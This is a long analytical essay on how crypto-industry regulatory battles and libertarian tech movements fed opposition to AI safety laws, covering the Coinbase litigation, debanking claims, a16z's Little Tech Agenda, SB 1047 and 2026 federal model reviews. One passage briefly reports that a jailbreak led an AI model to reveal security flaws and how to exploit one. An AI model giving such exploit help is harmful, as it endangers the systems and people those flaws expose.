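# How cryptocurrency and libertarian tech communities shape opposition to AI safety regulation

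## The crypto policy fights and the people who fought them

AI safety laws require developers of the most capable AI models to assess, disclose or limit the risk of severe harm. US state legislators began writing such laws in earnest in 2024, and some of the people who organised against them had just come from the crypto industry's fight with federal regulators. From about 2021 to 2024, that industry (the companies, investors and advocacy groups that build, trade or fund cryptocurrencies and other digital assets) fought regulators in the courts, in Congress and in elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had large holdings in both crypto and AI and took an active part in both disputes. A number of lobbyists, donors and libertarian writers also moved from the crypto dispute to the AI one. It is harder to say how much the crypto fight shaped opposition to AI safety laws,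 because large technology companies and general business lobbies also oppose these laws for their own reasons.

### What the crypto industry and its regulators fought over

A cryptocurrency runs on a blockchain, a ledger copied on every computer in a network, so no bank has to vouch for it. People who lend the network computing power earn coins, such as bitcoin. Programs that run on a blockchain can also issue tokens. Judge Thomas Ambro of the federal appeals court in Philadelphia explained in *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025) that some tokens can be used to pay for a service, some give their holders votes over a project, and some represent ownership of another asset.

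The main quarrel was over whether tokens are securities, like shares and bonds. If they are, whoever sells them to the public must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish information about the business, and the exchanges where people trade them must register too. American courts settle doubtful cases with the Howey test, from a 1946 Supreme Court decision about a Florida company that sold strips of citrus grove along with contracts to tend the trees. Under the test, a deal is an "investment contract", and therefore a security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. A token sold to pay for software that does not exist yet closely resembles such a contract, but Bitcoin does not, because no company issues it.

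The SEC first applied the test to tokens in July 2017, in a report on an investment scheme called The DAO, and its staff published a longer list of factors in 2019. For some years the SEC mostly pursued frauds and tokens that resembled shares. An early exception was its suit against the payments company Ripple and two executives, Brad Garlinghouse and Chris Larsen, filed in December 2020. The suit ended in August 2025, when both sides dropped their appeals, according to the SEC's *Ripple Labs, Inc., Bradley Garlinghouse, and Christian A. Larsen* (2025). In November 2022, the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and turned out to be a fraud. In 2023 the SEC brought enforcement actions against the big exchanges. Its chair, Gary Gensler, said in October 2023 that the vast majority of crypto assets probably met the test.

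Crypto companies had two other grievances. They accused bank regulators of pressing banks to close crypto companies' accounts, a practice they call debanking. They also objected when the government held programmers responsible for what other people did with their software. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that pools users' coins so that outsiders cannot easily tell who paid whom, because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. A year later prosecutors charged two of its developers. An appeals court held in November 2024 that the Treasury could not sanction the parts of the program that nobody owns or can change. In August 2025 a jury nevertheless convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges. Storm's supporters argue, among other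 things, that code is speech. AI raises a similar question about developers' responsibility, because some release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download and cannot control how people use them.

### Regulation by enforcement: the Coinbase case

"Regulation by enforcement" is the complaint that an agency makes rules by suing companies instead of publishing them first. The dispute between the SEC and Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, helps show how much merit the complaint has, because it reached two courts and brought out the best arguments on each side.

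In July 2022 Coinbase petitioned the SEC for new rules on digital assets, listing practical obstacles to obeying the existing ones. Many blockchain networks have no company behind them that could register a token or make the required disclosures. Brokers must keep "physical possession or control" of their customers' securities, and the SEC's staff generally did not accept that holding the cryptographic key to a token counted. Tokens also have uses besides investment, such as paying network fees, and those uses would suffer if every transaction had to pass through a registered exchange.

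The SEC had not answered Coinbase's petition when it sued the company in June 2023. The SEC (2023) alleged that Coinbase had combined the work of an exchange, a broker and a clearing agency (which settles trades) without registering as any of them. Gensler pointed out that other securities markets keep these functions apart, and the agency said that customers had lost the protection of inspections, record-keeping requirements and safeguards against conflicts of interest. FTX had shown the danger seven months earlier, when it failed after passing customers' money to a trading firm that its founder also owned. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, added that a company cannot ignore rules just because it would prefer different ones. The SEC turned down the petition in December 2023, giving its reasons in a single paragraph.

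Katherine Polk Failla, the trial judge in New York, let nearly all of the SEC's suit against Coinbase go ahead. Failla (2024), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc. and Coinbase Global, Inc*, wrote that the transactions fell "comfortably within the framework" that courts had used for nearly eighty years. She dismissed only the claim that Coinbase acted as a broker by offering its Wallet application, which customers use to store their own assets. She also rejected the argument that Coinbase had lacked fair notice, because the SEC had given it through written guidance, litigation and other actions, as Fortune (2024) reported. Failla had to take the SEC's allegations as true and decide whether they would amount to a violation, so her ruling was not a final verdict.

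Coinbase partly won the second round, over the rejected petition. Ambro and two colleagues held in January 2025 that an agency may make policy through individual cases. The Supreme Court has said so since 1947, and the National Labor Relations Board has made nearly all its rules that way. A company that thinks a particular suit is unfair can argue that in its defense, but it cannot use that objection to force the agency to write general rules. The SEC did have to explain its refusal, however, and one sentence saying it disagreed was not enough. The judges sent the matter back to the SEC for a better explanation. They declined to order it to make rules, reserving that remedy for cases such as a workplace regulator's nine-year delay over a carcinogen, where lives and not only money were at stake.

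Stephanos Bibas, one of the three, wrote a concurrence that is the fullest judicial statement of the industry's grievance. The SEC had sued Coinbase and its rival Binance a day apart. Of the tokens that both exchanges listed, it named six as securities only in the Coinbase suit and three others only in the Binance suit. Some brokers accepted Gensler's invitation to register, then learned that they could deal only in bitcoin and ether. Coinbase screened new tokens with a questionnaire based on the Howey test, and the SEC used the questionnaire as proof that the company knew the law. Bibas thought the penalties worked like criminal punishment, which the Constitution forbids when people cannot tell beforehand what is illegal. He accused the agency of pursuing a ban that it was unwilling to put in a rule.

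That is strong criticism of how the SEC behaved, but weaker criticism of the idea that securities law covers tokens at all. Bibas conceded that the question of fair notice was not properly before his court. It was before Failla, who decided it the other way. The complaint is also much older than crypto. Roberta Karmel, a former SEC commissioner, made it in her 1982 book *Regulation by Prosecution*. Opponents of an AI law who use the phrase may have picked it up from Coinbase's lawyers, or they may be repeating a complaint that American businesses have made for decades.

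No court settled the matter, because the government changed. In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, the SEC (2025) dropped the Coinbase suit, saying its decision did not rest on any assessment of the case's merits. Mark Uyeda, the acting chair, said the agency had expressed its views on crypto largely through enforcement and would now develop policy in the open. In March 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a smaller agency that oversees futures markets, issued a joint interpretation of how securities law applies to crypto. On 30 October the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said in Dallas that most crypto assets are not in themselves securities, the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 reported in *美SEC主席艾金斯：多數加密資產本身非證券* (2026). An August proposal would exempt some crypto offerings from registration, including those that raise up to $5 million over four years,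 according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026).

Once another president appoints another chair, the SEC can drop an interpretation or a proposal, as it did the lawsuits. The industry therefore wanted a statute, the Clarity Act, which would have given the CFTC most of the oversight of crypto. Critics saw this as a way to escape the SEC, the stricter regulator, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). A motion to take up the bill failed by 49 votes to 50 on 15 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The industry lost most of the argument before Failla, won half of it before Ambro, and failed in the Senate, but it still got nearly everything it had asked of the SEC because an election replaced the people in charge.

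### Who took the industry's side

The crypto industry quickly became a force in elections. Roberts (2024), in *The backers of an $85 million super PAC love crypto*, recalls the Bitcoin Foundation of 2013, which raised a few million dollars, appeared briefly before a Senate committee and collapsed in scandal two years later. By early 2024, the industry's main super PAC network, Fairshake, and its affiliates had at least $85 million. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

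Court filings provide a second list of names. In New York, a16z and the crypto investor Paradigm filed a joint brief for Coinbase, and the Blockchain Association and Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, also filed briefs supporting the company, according to case documents collected by Law360. In the appeals court, the US Chamber of Commerce filed a brief for Coinbase, and the Satoshi Action Fund, which promotes state laws to protect bitcoin mining, filed another jointly with the Texas Blockchain Council. In 2025, Lummis introduced a Senate bill that would shield AI developers from some lawsuits. The Chamber of Commerce had been fighting regulation for a century before bitcoin existed, so its presence on both lists is not much evidence about crypto's role.

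### The libertarian strands

Commentators often group several movements with different aims under the label "Silicon Valley libertarianism". The oldest is the cypherpunks, programmers who gathered around a mailing list in 1992. They held that people could use encryption to protect their privacy without anyone's permission. Eric Hughes, a founder of the list, wrote in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993) that nobody should expect governments or corporations to grant privacy out of kindness, so cypherpunks would write the software themselves. Bitcoin's design drew on their earlier plans for electronic money. They distrusted large companies as well as the state, and someone who shares that distrust today could fear an AI developer with a few hundred thousand chips at least as much as a law that regulates one.

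Permissionless innovation is a policy doctrine that came from Washington think tanks. Adam Thierer gave it its standard form in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), a book from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. He argues that the law should allow new technologies by default and deal with harms after they appear, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. The exception matters for AI because people who want AI safety laws believe they have made that case, while Thierer thinks they have not. Much of their disagreement is therefore about evidence rather than liberty.

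Jerry Brito connects this doctrine to crypto. He directed Mercatus's technology policy programme while Thierer was a fellow there, and both wrote for the same group blog, the Technology Liberation Front. In 2013 Mercatus published *Bitcoin: A Primer for Policymakers*, by Brito and Andrea Castillo, and Brito testified at the same Senate hearing as the Bitcoin Foundation. In 2014 he left to start Coin Center, the Washington research and advocacy group that later sued the Treasury over Tornado Cash, and he led it for ten years. Thierer moved to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, and in 2024 proposed that Congress stop the states from regulating AI for a period. One small office had thus employed both a leading advocate for crypto and a leading opponent of state AI laws. This does not show that crypto shaped Thierer's view of AI, since he had applied his doctrine to drones,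 driverless cars and the internet at large, and saw crypto as one more instance.

In 2001 Jason Sorens, then a graduate student, proposed the Free State Project, in which 20,000 libertarians would move to one small state and gain influence over its government. Participants chose New Hampshire. Its lower house has 400 members, each paid $100 a year, so a determined newcomer can win a seat, and several have. Some participants were early Bitcoin users. The project has no position on technology as such, but it offers supporters of an unusual bill a legislature where they can find sponsors.

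Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the youngest of these and owes least to libertarian thought. It spread on Twitter from 2022, largely through an anonymous account that *Forbes* later traced to the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Its name is a parody of effective altruism, the charitable movement many AI safety researchers come from. Its adherents want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible, and they tend to justify this by appealing to the growth of intelligence and energy use rather than to individual rights. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, drew on e/acc in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which lists Verdon's account among the movement's patron saints and "existential risk" among its enemies.

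Scholars have mostly looked for what such groups share. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, popularised the term "cyberlibertarianism" in *Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community* (1997), where he described it as enthusiasm for digital life joined to free-market ideas about freedom and government. David Golumbia went further in *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), arguing that the belief that governments cannot or should not regulate digital technology serves corporate power even when people on the left hold it. His claim is weak as history because it covers so many people that it cannot show how an idea moved from one campaign to another.

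The media scholar Dave Karpf doubts that belief has much to do with a16z's push for light rules on crypto and AI. In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) argues that the firm wants such rules because it owns stakes in both industries. He notes that it had put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into Fairshake, and argues that its partners are not real libertarians, since they also want government contracts for their companies. Financial interest explains a16z's consistency across two unrelated technologies better than cypherpunk philosophy does, but it does not explain the positions of Thierer or the New Hampshire legislators, who had no comparable investments.

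### What AI safety laws require, and who else opposes them

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is typical of the laws in dispute. It covers frontier models, the most capable of their time, and defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and not punish employees who raise concerns. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stricter bills would have added outside audits, a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, or liability for disasters. Laws of this kind set out their requirements in advance, as Coinbase had asked the SEC to do. But a duty to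 take "reasonable care" still leaves some room for the complaint that companies can't tell in advance what the rules require, because courts work out its meaning case by case.

Much of the opposition to AI safety laws would exist without cryptocurrency. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill stricter than the state's later SB 53. So did the state's Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, which dislike having to follow fifty sets of state rules on any subject. Some academics feared that liability would end the open release of models. Members of Congress from both parties worry that any delay would help China overtake American developers. AI companies also disagree with one another about regulation, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

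### How to tell inheritance from resemblance

Arguments, people, money and allies could all have passed from the crypto fights to the AI fights. An argument carries over when opponents of an AI law make the same case the crypto industry made, whether or not it fits AI. People carry over when the same lobbyist, lawyer, official or writer works on both. Money carries over when crypto companies, crypto fortunes or the industry's political committees fund a campaign about AI. Allies are the groups and politicians outside both industries who sided with crypto and later opposed AI safety laws.

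The best evidence for such a transfer is a document, such as a speech, court brief, bill or campaign filing, that draws the connection or shows who paid. A person involved in both fights is good evidence that the two camps knew each other, but weaker evidence that one influenced the other, because lobbyists and lawyers often change clients and Thierer would probably have opposed AI laws anyway. Similar arguments are the weakest evidence, especially when the argument is as old as the one Karmel made in 1982. If two campaigns merely sound alike, the most likely explanation is that both borrowed from common American complaints about regulators.

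## The claim that regulators would do to AI what they did to crypto

On 5 July 2024, while the SEC's suit against Coinbase was still in court, a16z's founders explicitly linked the crypto industry's main grievance to their fears about AI. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (2024) wrote that the government had let agencies use "brute force investigations, prosecutions, intimidation, and threats" against new industries such as blockchain. They added that agencies "are being green lit in real time to do the same to Artificial ...", but did not name an agency or a case to support the claim about AI.

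### The Little Tech Agenda

Little Tech is a16z's term for startups, as opposed to large, established technology companies. The firm's founders defend startups by pointing to regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. They argue that a successful startup grows until it can lobby for laws that no new rival can afford to obey. They see signs of this in the high cost of health care, education and housing.

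Besides blockchain and AI, Andreessen and Horowitz listed four grievances. They said agencies were pressing banks to cut off disfavoured startups and founders, and were stopping large companies from buying small ones. They also said federal buyers of defence and intelligence technology favoured big suppliers, and they objected to the government's proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, the rise in value of assets the owner has not sold. The complaint about acquisitions fits badly with the rest. Venture capital firms often make their money when a large company buys a startup they have funded, so on this point a16z wanted large companies to be free to buy their challengers. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* points out that Andreessen had also sat on Meta's board for years.

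The founders also announced that they would support politicians who supported Little Tech, oppose those who opposed it and work in good faith with anyone in between, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues". Fairshake, which a16z had helped to fund, already chose candidates solely by their positions on crypto. The founders proposed to apply the same test to AI, taxes and mergers.

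Part of their argument about AI is older than this list. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted Andreessen's complaint that "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" in AI, with rules so heavy that a newcomer would need "fleets of lawyers". Andreessen could have made this argument about competition even if crypto had never existed. The crypto fight added the claim that regulators will stretch their powers to crush an industry they dislike.

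### The endorsement of Trump

Eleven days after publishing the agenda, the founders endorsed Donald Trump on their podcast, in the episode *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024). Andreessen had earlier backed Bill Clinton, Al Gore, John Kerry, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. Fortune reported the next day that the founders gave taxes, AI and crypto as their main reasons for the change.

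Andreessen gave taxes the most weight. The Treasury wanted to tax unrealised gains at 25% a year for people with more than $100 million. A founder whose wealth is shares in a private company would have to keep selling parts of the company to pay the tax in cash. Andreessen called this "the final straw", so by his own account neither crypto nor AI was the deciding factor.

The founders accused the SEC of "going outside the law" to crush the crypto industry case by case. They complained that Joe Biden had vetoed a measure that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto, although leading Senate Democrats had voted for it. They had asked at least six times to meet Gensler, without success. Fortune noted that they left out some reasons for the scrutiny, including the fraud at FTX and venture capital firms' role in the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank.

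Their target on AI was an executive order that Biden signed in October 2023. Andreessen said it would create "an OPEC of AI", after the cartel of oil-exporting countries. The order was much milder. It required companies to share safety test results with the government, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). It did not limit how many companies could build large models or require a licence to release one. The Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and the founders said they had confirmed the promise with Trump over a three-hour dinner at his New Jersey golf club. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

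### Thirty founders without bank accounts

Andreessen brought the crypto industry's complaint about banks to a wider public on 26 November 2024, three weeks after the election, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "like 30 founders" had lost their bank accounts in four years. Nic Carter reproduces the exchange in *Marc Andreessen and the CFPB*. Andreessen put most of the blame on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an agency that polices lenders and payment companies. He said officials pressured banks privately, so that the government could deny involvement and customers had no rule to read and nobody to appeal to. According to Andreessen, an a16z employee had lost an account for having "crypto" in his job title. He added that these account closures were one of the reasons a16z's founders came to support Trump. When Rogan pressed him for examples, he talked about crypto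 startups and did not mention any AI founder who had lost an account.

Carter, a partner in the crypto investment firm Castle Island, coined the name Operation Choke Point 2.0 for regulators' alleged campaign to cut crypto off from banks. He did so in early 2023, after the fall of FTX, when banks were dropping crypto clients. The original Operation Choke Point was an Obama-era Justice Department programme that pressured banks to cut off industries with a high risk of fraud, including payday lenders. Critics said it punished legal businesses without any law or rule, and the first Trump administration ended it in 2017. Carter's most specific allegation was that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many banks, had secretly told banks to take no more than 15% of their deposits from crypto companies.

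Sceptics accept that banks cut off crypto companies but disagree about the reason. Schwartz (2024), in *As accusations of 'debanking' grip Silicon Valley*, argued that banks saw a risky industry collapse, heard regulators warn about it in public and decided that these customers were not worth the trouble. Schwartz asked Carter and Paul Grewal, chief legal officer of Coinbase, for proof that regulators had told banks to avoid crypto companies or had set a hard limit. Both acknowledged they had none. Carter said the orders had been oral and conceded, "All we have is circumstantial evidence."

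Critics were right that Andreessen had picked the wrong agency. The CFPB's director, Rohit Chopra, had spoken against payment companies that shut out customers for their opinions, and the agency had just issued a rule that would make large payment apps explain why they closed an account. Carter granted that Andreessen had overstated the CFPB's role and that the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, bore more of the blame. But he noted that the CFPB's new rule did not cover banks and that none of the 50 recent CFPB settlements he checked dealt with arbitrary loss of banking services. He also argued, correctly, that a16z's financial interest in a weaker CFPB did not make the story false, though that interest is a reason to ask for evidence. Andreessen offered none, as Axios' *Debanking and tech founders* noted, and listeners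 could not tell who had lost which services, or when.

Soon afterwards, the FDIC released 25 letters in which it had asked 24 institutions to pause crypto activities. Coinbase had sued the agency for its correspondence with banks. On 5 February 2025, under a new acting chairman, Travis Hill, the FDIC released 175 more documents. Hill said in a statement that the banks' requests had been "almost universally met with resistance". He said supervisors had repeatedly asked for more information, left banks waiting for months or directed them to stop, until "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying".

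Molly White, a longstanding critic of the crypto industry, went through the nearly 800 pages and reached a different conclusion in *The crypto industry's debanking smokescreen*. White found that most of the letters concerned banks that wanted to sell crypto themselves, for example through a mobile app or a bitcoin machine in the lobby. When several banks asked whether they also had to report ordinary accounts they held for crypto companies, FDIC staff said no. In a discussion of crypto customers who handled a lot of cash, an FDIC official said, "we are not asking the bank to exit these relationships".

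Hill and White contradict each other less than it seems. In his statement, Hill described what happened to banks that tried to offer crypto products, but he did not accuse the FDIC of ordering banks to close anyone's account. White looked for such an order and found none. Two congressional hearings that week did not settle the matter. Grewal told a House committee that the FDIC had worn banks down with examinations and questions, while Al Green, a Texas Democrat, called Operation Choke Point 2.0 "a fake program". White thought Green was wrong to demand a document bearing that name, since officials can apply pressure without writing it down. She also objected to a Federal Reserve manual that told staff to consider whether a bank's leaders were associated with "controversial commentary".

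White argued that the lack of proof was telling, now that Republicans controlled the government and could open its files. That argument was weak in February 2025, when Trump had been in office for less than a month and Hill's review was still under way, but it gets stronger each year that no written order comes to light. Later in 2025, the FDIC changed course and told banks they could take up crypto activities without its prior approval, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

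The evidence therefore supports Andreessen's account of the method better than his account of the victims. Bank supervisors did discourage a legal line of business through questions, delays and private letters, without first publishing a rule against it. His figure of 30 founders is plausible but unverified. Carter thought it likely because all of the roughly 80 companies in his firm's portfolio had had trouble with banks, but that doesn't prove the government ordered it. The released letters give still less support to Andreessen's claim that regulators mainly targeted "their political enemies".

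### What Biden's officials said about AI startups

In the same interview, Andreessen said that officials had explained their plans for AI to a16z at meetings in Washington in the spring of 2024. According to a transcript by Inside Analysis, he said the government would allow two or three large companies and control them completely, and that officials had told him "don't even start startups", because "There's no way we're going to permit that to happen". When Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting, Andreessen replied, "You endorse Donald Trump". Power Line's *Is it still a conspiracy theory if it's true* (2024) included the clip. In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had also advised against funding AI startups. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that he had come away "very scared".

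In July, the founders had given a different account of their dealings with the White House. They said they had met Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, among others. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, Horowitz complained that people in the White House thought they knew "that startups aren't going to be important" and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". This is a common forecast, since training a frontier model costs too much for most startups. Four months later, Andreessen instead described a threat. The two men may have interpreted the same remarks differently, or had different conversations in mind. The Little Tech Agenda, which they published after the meetings, also does not mention a plan to forbid AI startups. This is odd, because nothing else on its list would have been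 as serious for a firm whose business is funding startups.

Andreessen's other story from these meetings did come out in July. He had warned officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its applications, might mean banning certain kinds of mathematics. By his account, which he called "verbatim", an official answered that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could do so again. The United States did restrict nuclear research after 1945, so an official may well have mentioned the precedent. But Andreessen took it to mean that linear algebra could become a state secret, even though it is in textbooks all over the world.

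The best-known denial came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which would presumably have been one of the protected companies. When Weiss asked him about Andreessen's account in December 2024, he replied, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing", according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman had met with the administration and other AI companies, and said that nobody had ever proposed letting only a few companies build AI. He had an obvious interest in denying it, and he could not know what officials had said to a16z when he wasn't there. He was not defending the administration, though, since he doubted it was competent enough to carry out such a scheme.

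The administration's public actions do not look like the start of such a policy either. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting, for the time being, the open release of model weights, which many AI startups build on. Biden's last major rule on AI would have put export controls on chips and some model weights for certain countries, but, as The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) points out, he never tried to block a release inside the United States. This does not show what officials said in private, but it makes it unlikely that Andreessen had heard settled policy. More probably, one or more officials predicted that the market would be concentrated, and perhaps welcomed it because a few large companies are easier to supervise.

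### Whether the comparison holds

The crypto industry complained that the SEC applied an old law to past conduct and refused to write new rules. Most AI safety bills differ on all three points. Legislators debate and pass a new statute that takes effect later, so companies can read what it requires beforehand. California's SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for high-revenue developers, so nearly all startups avoid them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose building on that approach by regulating large AI developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. Critics may still think such laws are costly or useless, but the SEC's treatment of Coinbase isn't evidence for that.

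The comparison works better for what federal agencies did with existing laws. Biden's executive order imposed its reporting duty through the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government direct industrial production. Republicans and the industry saw this as overreach, according to Axios. It resembles the SEC's use of a test from a case about orange groves to regulate digital tokens. Four federal agencies had also announced in April 2023 that existing discrimination and consumer protection laws covered automated systems, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into OpenAI that summer. These actions best support the line about agencies "being green lit", though the founders did not cite them. They led to nothing on the scale of the SEC's campaign, and only the reporting duty had much to do with catastrophic risk.

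A rule published in advance can still be unclear. The Howey test had been public since 1946, yet crypto companies said they could not tell which tokens it covered. A duty of "reasonable care" could leave AI developers similarly unsure of what it requires. SB 53 reduces this uncertainty by requiring each large developer to write and follow its own safety plan. State officials still have some discretion, because they must judge whether a company has followed a plan that it may have worded loosely.

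The closest AI parallel to the banking complaint came in June 2026, under the president whom Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to submit new models for government review up to 30 days before release. The order, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, said it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from the public. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the department acted because a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, had led the model to point out security flaws in code and in one case to show how to exploit them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed, among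 other things, to coordinate future launches with the government.

OpenAI also came under pressure that month, and at first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to about 20 government-approved partners. When it released them to everyone on 9 July, it said the government had given it a green light, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Andreessen had told Rogan that the same thing happened with banks, where officials apply pressure, a private company acts, and "the government gets to say we didn't do it".

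Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, objected to the new system much as Coinbase had objected to the SEC. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called it an involuntary licensing regime in which "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. According to Politico reporting summarised by The Next Web, executives at AI companies said privately that the system was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. They were also afraid to press for clear rules, in case the government retaliated with more controls. Some supporters of AI safety laws also disliked the system. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it "maximally Not The Way" in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. By late June, Techdirt could find no public sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted their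 choice.

These events support the founders' fear that the government will exercise power over AI without written rules, but they weaken the conclusion that opponents of AI safety laws usually draw from that fear. Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department under Biden, blamed the improvisation on the administration's earlier dismissal of AI risks, which had left it without experts or preparation. In 2026 the industry asked for formal rules, as Coinbase had in 2022. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, said there was "a real need for a formal process" and wanted the federal government to establish it in an order or a statute. Ball proposed that government-certified independent auditors check each company against its own published safety plan, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing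 Is Voluntary*. His proposal is close to SB 53 with outside audits added.

A defender of a16z could answer that a statute creates a new regulator, and that anyone who watched the SEC and the FDIC from 2021 to 2024 should expect that regulator to go beyond the statute's text. The record on crypto gives that worry some support, which is a reason to write duties narrowly, let companies appeal quickly to a court and make officials put their demands in writing. But it doesn't make a good case for having no statute, because the pressure on banks in 2023 and on AI companies in 2026 came from officials acting without specific rules. As of September 2026 the reviews were still voluntary in name, and Altman was calling the one for OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

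## California's SB 1047 and the venture capital campaign against it

When Andreessen and Horowitz published their Little Tech Agenda in July 2024, their firm, a16z, was already fighting an AI safety bill in California. Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the California Senate, had released an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it as SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate passed it in May, 32 to 1. It still needed the Assembly's approval by the end of August and then Governor Gavin Newsom's signature, and a16z spent the summer trying to prevent both.

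### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would set the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

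The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

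Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and write a safety plan that described its tests and safeguards. Before releasing the model, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and let employees report dangers without punishment.

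The bill would have required companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model to identify their customers and record the wallet address of anyone who paid in cryptocurrency. Banks and crypto exchanges already had similar duties. Despite its crypto holdings, a16z did not mention the rule in its long letter against the bill.

Only the attorney general could sue developers for violating their safety duties. For a first violation, fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. Fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages or for an order to stop a violation.

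Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Developers could escape most duties only by making a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably concluding that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, as Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains. They also had to certify compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new regulator called the Frontier Model Division. In June legislators added the $100 million floor and made clear that the shutdown duty ended once a model was no longer under its developer's control. In August they removed the perjury penalty and the division, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care". Anthropic had made removing the division a condition of its support, according to The Markup's *Why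 Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The bill still included a nine-member board, which would have had to approve changes to the thresholds.

### The campaign

Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February. In May and June, a16z's partners and some startup founders joined them, and programmers who identified with effective accelerationism tried to rally others, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, made the firm's case on its podcast. In an edited version, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), he urged people to read the bill, phone their Assembly member and post about it on Twitter. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign, the firm also had a website, stopsb1047.com, and hired one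 of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, circulated a separate letter that more than 130 founders signed. Wiener (2024) told both firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* on 1 July that several of their claims were false, and complained that neither had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill.

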